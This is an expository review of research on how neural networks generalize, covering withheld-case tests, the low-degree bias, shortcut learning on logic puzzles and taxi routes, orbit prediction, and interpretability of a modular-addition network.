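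One test used pictures of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two block. The top-left digit, called the pointer, determines which of the other three is the answer. If the pointer is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit; if it is 4 to 6, the bottom-left; and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom-right. When the training and test pictures came from the same source, two standard image networks, VGG and ResNet, scored 100% on both sets.

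Zhang and colleagues then changed the training pictures so that 1, 2 and 3 never appeared in the top right, 4, 5 and 6 never in the bottom left, and 7, 8, 9 and 0 never in the bottom right. Every digit and every pointer still appeared somewhere in the training pictures. The test pictures contained only the missing combinations, such as a 2 in the top right. Both networks again got 100% of their training pictures right, but they did worse than guessing on the test.

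To see why, Zhang and colleagues looked at the scores a network gave to each possible answer. In three test pictures with a pointer of 0, the right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the network gave all three very low scores. In training, a pointer of 0 had never gone with any of these answers, because those digits never appeared in the top right. The network had learned this negative association, which held in every training picture. The association was useful in training because it eliminated three or four answers before the network had read the second digit, but it eliminated the right answer in every test picture.

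Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the networks were matching new pictures to similar old ones. The low score can't confirm that. A network that copied the answer from the most similar training picture would fail here, because no training picture that points to the top right has the answer 2. But a network would also fail if it found and read the right digit but never gave an answer that hadn't appeared with that pointer in training.

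### A window missing from the digit task

The other test used strings of digits. In each string, a pointer leads to a window of m + 1 digits, and the answer is the last digit of their sum. Zhang and colleagues kept the window (0, 1, ..., m) out of training for every pointer, then tested the networks only on strings where the pointer led to that window. In harder versions, they also withheld some or all of the other orders of the same digits. For m = 1 and m = 2, the networks that trained successfully scored 100%, even when every order had been withheld. They can't have been looking up the answers in a stored list of windows, even one that ignored the order of the digits.

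Zhang and colleagues kept only the runs that "trained successfully", and they describe the runs they dropped in two ways. In one place, they say they discarded runs with a training accuracy below 60%. That is reasonable, since we can't learn much about generalisation from a network that never learned its training examples. Elsewhere, they say they excluded "slow learners", some of which fitted all their training examples but did badly on new ones. Excluding these removes the failures that the test was meant to detect. Without a count of the dropped runs, the result shows that such networks can get a withheld window right, but not how often they do.

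The test has another weakness, which Zhang and colleagues don't mention but which can be inferred from its design. Every test string has the same right answer. The digits in the window add up to

0 + 1 + ... + m = m(m + 1)/2

which is 1 for m = 1 and 3 for m = 2, whatever the pointer and the other digits are. A network that answered 3 to everything would score 100% on the test for m = 2.

The actual networks weren't doing that, because they also got their training strings right. The training data didn't favour the answer 3 either. Of the 1,000 possible three-digit windows, 100 have that answer, and withholding six of them makes 3 slightly rarer than the other answers. But if a network treats all pointers alike, the test amounts to a single question, and a network that answered it arbitrarily would score 100% one time in ten. That makes any one perfect score less impressive, though luck is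 a poor explanation for a long series of successes.

A network might also get the withheld window right without adding. The training set contains nine of the ten windows that start with 0, 1, leaving out only the one that ends in 2. Those nine windows have nine different answers, so only 3 is left. A network that had learned only that changing the last digit always changes the answer could find 3 by elimination. Withholding a few dozen windows with different sums would make both luck and elimination much less likely to succeed.

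The two tests probably came out differently because withholding cases left different patterns in the remaining data. In the picture task, three or four answers no longer occurred at all with a given pointer, so the networks could learn to associate that pointer with only the other answers. In the digit task, each pointer still occurred with all ten answers, so the networks had no such association to learn.

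### The training data can fit several rules

The picture networks' mistake was understandable. In all their training examples, the answer was never 2 when the pointer was 0, and nothing in the pictures indicated that this pattern was accidental. Several rules fit any incomplete set of examples, and they give different answers for the withheld cases.

Abbe and colleagues work through an example with only four bits, each written as +1 or −1. Multiplying bits gives their parity, because the product is −1 when an odd number of them are −1. The first bit is the pointer. If it is +1 the answer is x₂x₃, and if it is −1 the answer is x₃x₄. As a single formula, this is

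f = ½x₂x₃ + ½x₃x₄ + ½x₁x₂x₃ − ½x₁x₃x₄

Now suppose that x₂ is always +1 in training, so that only 8 of the 16 possible inputs occur. Multiplying by x₂ then changes nothing, and the training data fit this formula equally well:

g = ½x₃ + ½x₃x₄ + ½x₁x₃ − ½x₁x₃x₄

The training examples also fit 254 other rules, because each of the eight missing inputs could have either answer. Abbe and colleagues propose that many networks tend towards g because its terms have the lowest *degree*, meaning the number of bits multiplied together. Both formulas contain a term of degree 3, but g uses a lower-degree term wherever one is equivalent on the training data.

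| x₁ | x₂ | Right answer (f) | Learned answer (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | x₃ | x₃ |
| −1 | +1 | x₃x₄ | x₃x₄ |
| +1 | −1 | −x₃ | x₃ |
| −1 | −1 | x₃x₄ | x₃x₄ |

The first two rows are the training data, and g fits them perfectly. It is wrong on every input in the third row, and that row contains half of the withheld inputs and a quarter of all inputs. Each wrong answer is off by 2, so its squared error is 4, and the average over all inputs is 1. Abbe and colleagues give the error as 1/2 because they measure half the average squared difference.

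The true rule, f, applies the same operation, parity, to whichever window the pointer selects, while g copies a bit for one pointer value and takes the parity of two bits for the other. Abbe and colleagues suggest that f may therefore have the shorter description, so a learner that favoured short descriptions could recover it from the same eight examples.

The example generalises. The *Boolean influence* of bit k on a rule f is

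Inf(k) = P(flipping bit k changes the answer)

for a randomly chosen input. If a network learns the lowest-degree function after bit k was frozen, it acts as though the bit were still frozen. It is then wrong on a withheld input exactly when flipping the bit would change the answer, so the share of withheld inputs it gets wrong equals the influence. In the example, x₂ matters only when the pointer is +1, so its influence is 1/2. For the parity of all the bits, every bit has an influence of 1, and the network gets every withheld input wrong. A bit that rarely matters costs it almost nothing. So a good score on withheld cases may only mean that the frozen bit was unimportant.

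Abbe and colleagues checked this on a pointer task with three pointer bits, eight other bits and a majority vote over windows of up to three. They froze each of the eight bits in turn and averaged the results of 40 runs for each. The errors of an MLP and a transformer were close to the influence of the frozen bit. The MLP-Mixer followed the same trend but did worse.

### How general is the preference for low degree?

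Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, extended the idea from frozen bits to other kinds of missing data. In one example, a network has to learn the majority of three votes, but voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. The true rule has degree 3:

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

The lowest-degree function that fits the training data has degree 2:

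(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

If voters 1 and 2 both vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, this second formula gives +1, so the lone voter wins.

Abbe and colleagues proved that certain simple models end up with the lowest-degree function. One is a network whose hidden units keep their random starting weights, for which the result holds as the numbers of hidden units and irrelevant bits grow. In their experiments, transformers that could use context from both directions did nearly the same. An MLP had a weaker tendency toward low degree and learned a mixture of the low-degree function and the true one.

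The preference can also disappear. When the task was the parity of four bits, one of them frozen, and the input contained no other bits, the transformer almost recovered the true rule. Adding a few irrelevant bits brought the low-degree function back. The direction in which a transformer reads also made a difference. In one experiment, each position could see only itself and earlier positions, and the network had no separate code for position. The rule was x₀x₁, with x₀ frozen at +1. The network learned, on average,

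0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁

When x₀ = −1, the two terms nearly cancel and leave −0.10x₁, which has the right sign but is close to zero. When x₁ was the frozen bit, the network's output did not depend on x₁, as usual.

The pattern is even less regular when the inputs are not bits. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, consider multiplication when at least one factor is 1 in every training example. The simpler formula x₁ + x₂ − 1 then fits all the examples, but a network that learned it would answer 6 for 3 × 4. They found that transformers sometimes learned the lowest-degree function and sometimes a higher-degree one. In another example, the right answer is 1 for every input, and the first number is always 1 in training. A model with random hidden units learned (2/5)x₁ + 3/5 instead of the constant, so it would answer 3 if the first number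 were 6.

Lintilhac (2026) points out in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* that much of the evidence that transformers prefer low-degree functions is still experimental. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related result. When inputs are long enough, practically all transformers with random weights have some input for which changing any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such input. In the paper's experiments, this bias persisted after training.

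An engineer who knows the structure of a task can change the preference. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, trained transformers on the parity of two bits with one of the four combinations missing. An ordinary transformer scored 100% on the combinations it had seen and 0% on the missing one. They then added a mask, a table of adjustable numbers that increases the flow of information between some positions and reduces it between others. With a mask that linked the two relevant bits, the transformer scored 100% on both the seen and missing combinations. When they built the same pattern into the starting weights instead, the score on the missing combination stayed at 0%, apparently because training overwrote the pattern. The mask gave the successful networks information about which bits belong together, but their success still shows that transformers can represent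 the right rule and learn it through training.

### An entry that the other data imply

Training data with a frozen bit contain nothing that favours the true rule over its rivals, but the data in Gray's experiments do. These experiments use cellular automata, which are rows of zeros and ones that change in steps. In the main version, each cell's next value is the parity of its own value and those of its two neighbours. The rule's table has eight entries, one for each pattern of three bits. Gray picked one entry and never corrected the network's prediction for it, at any cell or step.

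The missing pattern's nearest neighbours all have the wrong answer, and counting more distant patterns as well doesn't help. Suppose the missing pattern is 000, for which the right answer is 0. Three patterns differ from it in one bit and have the answer 1, three differ in two bits and have the answer 0, and 111 has the answer 1. If a pattern at distance d casts a vote of weight w(d), the totals are

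for 0: 3w(2)
for 1: 3w(1) + w(3)

A nearer pattern counts at least as much as a farther one, so w(1) is at least w(2), and the right answer can't win. The same is true whichever pattern is missing. Gray proves corresponding results for several standard methods, including kernel methods and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

Small two-layer transformers nevertheless recovered the entry in some runs. Gray counts a run as successful if the network gets at least 70% of the withheld values right.

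| Rule and training | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Parity of three cells, 50 passes through the data, all eight patterns | 8 of 80 |
| Parity of three cells, 220 passes, the six patterns with no success before | 47 of 60 |
| An easier rule on five cells, 50 passes, 8 of 32 entries withheld | 10 of 10 |

The eight early successes all came from two of the eight patterns. With longer training, all ten runs succeeded on four of the other six patterns, but only three runs succeeded on one of the last two and four on the other. The five-cell rule was easier because it left 24 entries visible instead of seven. All ten runs still succeeded with 14 of its entries withheld, but none did with 16. The proof about similarity doesn't cover this rule, because the rule isn't pure parity.

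The transformers could recover the entry because they predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next. A wrong value for the missing entry at one step leads to wrong values nearby at the next, and Gray did correct many of those. On the five-cell rule, accuracy on the withheld entries averaged 96.7% when the network passed on its predictions as probabilities and 65.5% when it first rounded them to 0 or 1. When it predicted only one step, accuracy was 63.1%, about what always giving the most common answer would score. Recovery is rarer with rounding but still happens. On another three-cell rule, 10 of 60 runs with rounding succeeded on patterns that a vote of the nearest neighbours gets wrong.

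The other data therefore implied the missing entry, even though it was withheld from the network. Gray checked this with an algebraic solver, which could not determine the withheld values from one step of data but determined all of them from two steps, with about 31 equations for every 12.5 unknowns. The network had to infer the values from the other data, which it could not have done by similarity alone. Gray is right that this refutes the claim that transformers can *only* interpolate between examples. It doesn't show that a network will learn the right rule when its data fit more than one.

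Networks often get withheld cases wrong even when the training data determine the answer. In another experiment, Gray trained transformers on chains of two operations, drawn from seven such as AND, OR and XOR, and withheld one of the 49 possible pairs. The networks got 88–94% of chains with familiar pairs right. On withheld pairs they averaged 41.8%, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2% across pairs, and the best similarity method averaged 4.3%. But a program that worked out a table for each operation from the training chains and then tried every pair scored above 99% on all seven pairs for which Gray reports its results.

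Part of the difficulty may come from the network's design. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) tests whether transformers can combine two facts they have learned separately but never had to use together. Ordinary transformers struggle with this, but transformers that run the same layers several times learned to do it, presumably because a fact stored in those layers is available at both steps of the reasoning.

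### Larger numbers and longer inputs

All these withheld cases fall within the range of the training data. The missing window contains ordinary digits, and the missing pattern contains ordinary bits. A network may get such cases right and still fail just outside that range.

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained transformers of four sizes to add and subtract single digits, and withheld the four questions that combine 5 and 7. The smallest network, with about 1,460 weights, answered all four correctly in ten attempts each. The larger ones, with between 5,260 and 10.6 million weights, got none of the 40 attempts right, although they answered the questions they had trained on. On questions with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single digits, the smallest network scored 0% on addition and 4.75% on subtraction. Barron and White conclude that it had not learned a general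 procedure for arithmetic.

That is probably right, but the test was hard. The network had never seen a two-digit number in a question, and in 12 + 15 the plus sign is one place further along than it had ever been in training. The perfect score on 5 and 7 also calls for some caution, because Barron and White tested each network every 250 steps, including on the withheld questions, and reported its best result. The larger networks had the same advantage and still failed, but that doesn't mean large networks can't add, since the transformer in *Grokking* was also far larger than the smallest network here and learned modular addition.

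Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, separated difficulty with adding from the difficulty with reading longer numbers that Barman and colleagues had encountered. Shintani trained a small transformer on all 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers, written like 49+07=056, and it got 92% of them exactly right. When the same sums were written with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. The sums were no harder than before, so what the network had learned was tied to particular positions in the string.

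Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the padded sums to 44%, but accuracy on genuine three-digit sums stayed at or near 0%. Shintani traced this to the hundreds digit. When both numbers are below 100, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 if it doesn't. The network had learned to output only the carry there. As with the frozen bit, the training data fit both this shortcut and the real rule, which also adds the hundreds digits of the two numbers. Adding examples aimed at this confusion weakened it, while adding the same amount of the old kind of data did not. After more rounds of targeted examples, the network got between 54% and 70% of three-digit sums exactly right, depending on where they carried.

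So part of the failure was about layout and part was about arithmetic. Gray takes the more generous view that transformers fail on longer inputs because of how they encode position, not because of a limit on what they can compute. There is good evidence that position matters. A transformer takes in all the symbols at once, so it needs a code for their order. If it learns a separate code for each place, places beyond the longest training input have no trained code, as *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes. Other designs encode the distance between symbols. On a task that required only picking out a symbol by its position, *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) found that transformers with this type of code applied the rule to longer inputs, while those with codes for fixed places applied it only within the training range.

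The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) calls position encoding the main cause of failure on longer numbers. No standard encoding solves the problem, according to the survey. With encodings based on distance, longer numbers still involve distances that never occurred in training, and an encoding that favours nearby symbols makes it harder to carry a digit across a long sum. In Shintani's experiments, better position encodings alone left exact accuracy on the padded sums at essentially zero.

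Networks can fail on withheld cases even when every input position is familiar. Abbe and colleagues (2024) trained an MLP on the parity of 15 bits, using only strings with a limited number of −1s. Every string had the same length, so the test contained no unfamiliar positions. The lower the limit, the less of the true parity function the network learned. They proved that if training strings contain at most r bits equal to −1, some function of degree r or less fits them all, and a network biased toward low-degree functions will learn that function instead of parity. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) varied problem length and depth separately. Its networks were nearly perfect within their training range, but did badly on longer problems and especially badly on deeper ones. Having the network write out intermediate steps almost always helped.

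A well-designed length test can separate the difficulty of longer inputs from the difficulty of unfamiliar addresses. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), each question refers to an address in the input, and training includes every address used in the test questions. Longer inputs only add positions that no question refers to. The paper scores each design by the best of its five runs, which is a fair way to find out what a design can learn but doesn't show what it usually learns.

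On some tasks, networks now do well far beyond their training lengths. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) trained networks on inputs with maximum lengths from 11 to 51 symbols and tested them on inputs about ten times as long, with 20 runs for each setting. Accuracy was 100% on First, where the answer depends on the first symbol, and 83–91% on majority votes. On a third task, Index, one version of the network scored 55–60% and another 63–91%. The perfect score is surprising because *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* predicts that transformers are practically unable to learn First. Random transformers nearly always have some inputs for which changing any single symbol leaves the answer the same, but First has none, because changing the first symbol always changes the answer. The networks that succeeded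 had position codes, which may be how they overcame the bias toward functions with such inputs.

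## Can a network score highly by cues that only go along with the answer?

Shintani's network, which output only the carry in the hundreds column, had learned a shortcut rather than storing its training sums or learning to add. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the data at hand without being the rule. It also works on new questions if they come from the same source as the training data, so a network that relies on one can do very well on an in-distribution test.

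*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes a well-known case in which networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard training data, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it, and networks learned to look for this overlap. They tended to accept that "the lawyer thanked the judge" implies "the judge thanked the lawyer". Larger language models later did much better on such sentences.

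### A logic task that a network could solve exactly

With ordinary language it is hard to say what the full rule would be. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the pointer task) used logic puzzles, for which the rule is known. A puzzle in their task, SimpleLogic, looks like this:

- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is tired.
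- Rules: If kind, then calm. If calm and tired, then quiet. If loud, then proud.
- Question: Is Alice quiet?

The answer is yes, and reaching it takes two steps. If the question were whether Alice is proud, the answer would be no, because nothing in the puzzle proves that she is loud. The adjectives are only labels, so knowing what "kind" means doesn't help. Each puzzle uses between 5 and 30 adjectives and at most four times as many rules, and takes at most six steps.

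A simple procedure called forward chaining solves every such puzzle. It starts from the facts, applies each rule whose conditions are all proved, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears.

Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT, an early language model with 12 layers, can carry out this procedure. They chose the weights by hand. The first layer sorts the text into rules, and each later layer does one round of forward chaining. For every condition of a rule, the layer looks up whether some earlier round has proved it, and gets a number between 0.8 and 1 if so and between 0 and 0.2 if not. It adds the three numbers to get s (rules with fewer than three conditions get extra ones that are always true) and computes

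10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the result is 1; otherwise, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. The hand-built network solved every puzzle of up to ten steps, so if a trained BERT fails on six-step puzzles, the reason can't be that the network is too small.

### Near-perfect on one set of puzzles, near chance on another

To train BERT, Zhang and colleagues generated puzzles in two ways. In the rules-first method, they drew facts and rules at random and then worked out the answer. In the answers-first method, they randomly chose which adjectives were true of Alice and then drew facts and rules that agreed with those choices. Either method can produce any puzzle in the task, but each makes some puzzles more common than others. Each dataset had 560,000 puzzles, split equally by number of reasoning steps.

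| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

BERT does well on each set when it has trained on that set, so the drop doesn't come from one set being harder. The drop also isn't limited to long chains, since the network trained on answers-first puzzles scored 66.9% on rules-first puzzles that take a single step.

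A network trained on both sets together scored high on both. But when Zhang and colleagues changed the answers-first method slightly to give puzzles more alternative proofs, the network's accuracy on six-step puzzles was 55.2%. It had apparently learned cues specific to the two generators rather than the rule.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a puzzle can make more statements provable without making any unprovable, so puzzles with many rules are more likely to have the answer yes.

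A tiny version of the task is small enough to count by hand. Suppose there are three adjectives, A, B and C. The only fact is A, and the question is always C. Each rule has one condition, so there are six possible rules: A→B, A→C, B→A, B→C, C→A and C→B. C is provable if the puzzle contains A→C, or both A→B and B→C. With three rules, there are 20 possible puzzles. Ten of them contain A→C, and another three contain the other two rules, so the answer is yes in 13 out of 20, or 65%. The same count for the other sizes gives:

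| Number of rules | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is yes | 0% | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

If each size is equally common, always answering yes is right 58% of the time. A program that only counts the rules, and answers yes when there are three or more, is right 85% of the time.

The real puzzles follow the same pattern. In the rules-first data, the answer is yes for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. The number of facts is also a cue, for the same reason. A less obvious cue is the average length of the rules, since a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one. Zhang and colleagues call such cues *statistical features*. They found that in the answers-first data, the share of yes answers also rises with the number of rules, but along a different curve. A network that has learned the curve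 for one set will misjudge puzzles from the other.

### What happens when researchers remove a cue

To remove the cue, one can discard puzzles until every rule count has as many yes answers as no answers. This wastes a lot of data. The rules-first set had 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, and only 339 remained after balancing. To end up with as many puzzles as before, with the same spread of rule counts, one has to generate many more at the start. If a share p of the puzzles with some value of the cue have the same answer, the factor is about

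1 / (2(1 − p))

Zhang and colleagues balanced the puzzles with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the set. To do this, they had to generate ten times as many puzzles. Balancing those with up to 110 rules would have required more than a hundred times as many.

Training on balanced data helped somewhat, raising accuracy on six-step answers-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%. The original network scored 95.5% on ordinary six-step puzzles but 88.3% on balanced ones, where the rule count no longer predicted the answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this whole drop to the network's use of the count. They probably attribute too much to it, because the network trained on balanced data also did worse on the balanced puzzles (94.4% against 97.0%). But that network's drop was much smaller, so the original network was very likely using the count.

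An accuracy of 68.1% is still poor, and the remaining cues are harder to remove because they combine. Of the puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer yes. The share rises to 97.5% if the average rule length also falls in a narrow range, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. By the formula above, balancing these groups takes about 5, 20 and 56 times as many puzzles, and someone has to think of each cue first.

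Even careful balancing can leave a cue behind. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, point out that earlier work balanced the unprovable puzzles by how far a solver must search backwards from the question. Most of those puzzles were still shallow when measured forwards from the facts, so a long forward chain suggested that the answer was yes.

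Vompa and Tammet added near-copies with the opposite answer instead of discarding puzzles. For example, they might replace a rule that the proof needs with a similar one that doesn't complete it. This cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019. On answers-first puzzles within the training range, the near-copies raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average for networks that also learned to write out the steps, but had no clear effect for the others. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network that depends on cues has little left to learn from once the cues are gone.

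Learning the steps seems to matter more than removing the cues. György and colleagues' transformer, which was trained to write out its reasoning, saw only rules-first SimpleLogic puzzles in training, with all their cues in place. It was still nearly perfect on puzzles from a second generator. Counting the rules helps a network guess the final answer, but not predict which fact comes next. Networks can also learn to answer without writing out the steps. Vompa and Tammet trained networks on both immediate answers and written-out reasoning. When they increased the number of layers from 8 to 128, immediate answers became about as accurate as written-out reasoning on puzzles of up to six steps. Writing out the steps was still better on longer puzzles.

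So Zhang and colleagues were right that BERT had not learned the rule. But their broader conclusion, that learning to reason from data is inherently difficult, applies mainly to data that contain only questions and final answers.

### Legal turns and the map of Manhattan

Some tests are easy to pass because they require very little. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, using no information about the board, makes an illegal move only when it picks a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

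The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gives the start, the destination and the list of turns, such as north or southwest. The network predicts the next turn and never sees the map. An intersection has about two exits on average, out of eight possible directions, so a random guess would be legal about 27% of the time. The trained networks' first choice was legal nearly 100% of the time. A network trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97% of new start and destination pairs.

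Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks tracked the taxi's location. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the destination is the same, the same turns are possible from there on. The researchers collected continuations in which a network gave every turn a probability above 1% after one route, and checked whether every turn also passed that threshold after the other. The *compression* score is the share of cases without a mismatch. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

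| Training rides | Legal next turns | Compression | Valid rides, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% | Detour at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | near 100% | 10% | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Random routes | near 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

The shortest-route rides averaged about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of rides would include at least one. About a third of the rides also failed, so a single detour was apparently often enough to make the network fail.

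Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the random-route network's rides implied, adding a false street only where a ride could not fit the real streets. This map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. When they put errors into correct rides at the same rate as the network's, the map drawn from those rides was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's errors were more than occasional slips, and that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

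For the random-route network, this conclusion was probably wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the network's internal activity. They could read off the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, and the correct next intersection for 89.2% of the possible moves they tested. But the network had trouble keeping track of its position on unusual rides. Training rides started about 9 moves from the destination, while those used to draw the map typically started 32 moves away. When the researchers strengthened the network's internal signal for its true position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

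They also showed that the compression score partly measures how hard the rest of the ride is. When they kept the two routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the network still nearly always placed both routes at the same intersection. The network's design also affects performance. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on the taxi task from adding layers and almost none from making the layers wider.

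The shortest-route network still seems to have relied on a shortcut. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read its position for only 12.7% of intersections, but it did encode a usable estimate of the destination's direction. Heading towards the destination is nearly always right on shortest routes, so the network could do well without tracking its exact position. Random routes offer no such cue. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. After forced moves, a network trained on artificially generated games played almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

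### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict orbits in ten million simulated solar systems and asked whether it had learned Newton's law. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, so its typical error was less than 1% of the typical spread of the positions.

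According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

To see whether the network used anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small number of examples of a new task. A learner that already works with masses and distances should pick up the force quickly. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. The researchers then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems, and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was

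F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't contain the distance at all. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

The five formulas show that the network's force predictions followed no simple law. They don't show that it contained five laws of gravity, because a formula search always returns a formula. In a broader test, Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose answers depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states, and their answers also often varied between similar states.

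It is less clear whether this makes the orbit predictions a shortcut. The planets in the simulation don't affect one another, so every orbit is an exact ellipse, and the researchers computed the orbits by solving Kepler's equation. A network that fitted ellipses correctly would predict every orbit in the task correctly. It would have learned a rule for orbits, though one that doesn't involve forces.

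*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that transformers can learn either description, depending on how much of the past they are given. It also identified a likely reason for the earlier failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used plain numbers, on simpler orbits with one planet, and added noise to the past positions during training.

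When the network was given the last 100 positions, researchers could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet goes next under Newton's law, but they provide little information for fitting an ellipse. The network given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because a whole curve is less sensitive to noise than two points.

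### When is a cue good enough?

Relying on a cue may be fine if it holds everywhere people will use the system. Zhang and colleagues accept this for most language tasks. A network that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable ought to learn that "happy" usually goes with praise. The ellipse network is the better choice for someone who only wants to know where a planet will be.

People rely on cues too. From across the street, we judge whether a shop is open by whether its lights are on, and we are usually right. But we also know what the lights indicate, and we can try the door if it matters. BERT showed no similar ability to switch to forward chaining when the rule count suggested the wrong answer.

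A small change in how people use a system can also make a cue fail. The shortest-route network would be an excellent guide in a city without road closures, but people normally encounter closed streets in real cities. Relying on cues is even harder to justify for logic puzzles, because a puzzle has the same answer whichever generator produced it, and users have no reason to prefer puzzles from the generator used in training.

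### How to test for a shortcut

An easy first check is to train a simple model on the suspected cue alone. In the three-adjective task, counting the rules gives 85%, so a score of 85% is no evidence that a network uses the content of the rules. A low score from the simple model excludes only this cue, and only in the form that model could use. Even if the simple model scores highly, the network may still have learned the rule, which would also give a high score.

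Researchers can test whether a network uses a cue by changing the cue while keeping the correct answer the same. In the three-adjective task, the rules B→A, C→A and C→B never help to prove C. Adding them to a puzzle whose correct answer is no raises the number of rules by three without changing the answer. If the network switches to yes, it was probably counting rules. Changing one cue at a time shows which cues matter, but researchers can only test the cues they already suspect.

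Testing a network on the same kind of question from a different source can expose cues that nobody has thought of, as the two puzzle generators did. To check that the new questions aren't simply harder, researchers can train a second network on them. If the second network does well, a drop in the first network's accuracy shows that it relied on something specific to its training data, but doesn't show what. High accuracy on the new questions is weaker evidence. After training on both generators, BERT did well on both, but a small change to one of them brought its accuracy close to chance.

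## Can the rule be found inside the network?

Researchers can read every weight in a network and every number it computes on the way to an answer, so they can try to work out its procedure directly instead of asking it more questions. This is like working out what a program does from its machine code, except that the network learned its procedure in training and nobody wrote it. This field is called mechanistic interpretability.

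Researchers typically record what each unit does on many inputs, look for a pattern, and propose a formula that would produce it. People easily see patterns that aren't there, so the formula needs checking. If it is correct, removing the parts of the network it requires should ruin the answers, and removing the rest should change little. The network should also still work when the formula replaces the part it describes. A good explanation should also predict which questions the network gets wrong.

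### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found the rule inside a network trained on modular addition with p = 113. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and added their angles.

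The procedure is easy to follow with p = 7. Take 5 + 4, which should give 2. Each step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine:

5: cosine −0.223, sine −0.975
4: cosine −0.901, sine −0.434

To add the angles x and y, it multiplies these numbers together:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223
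sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

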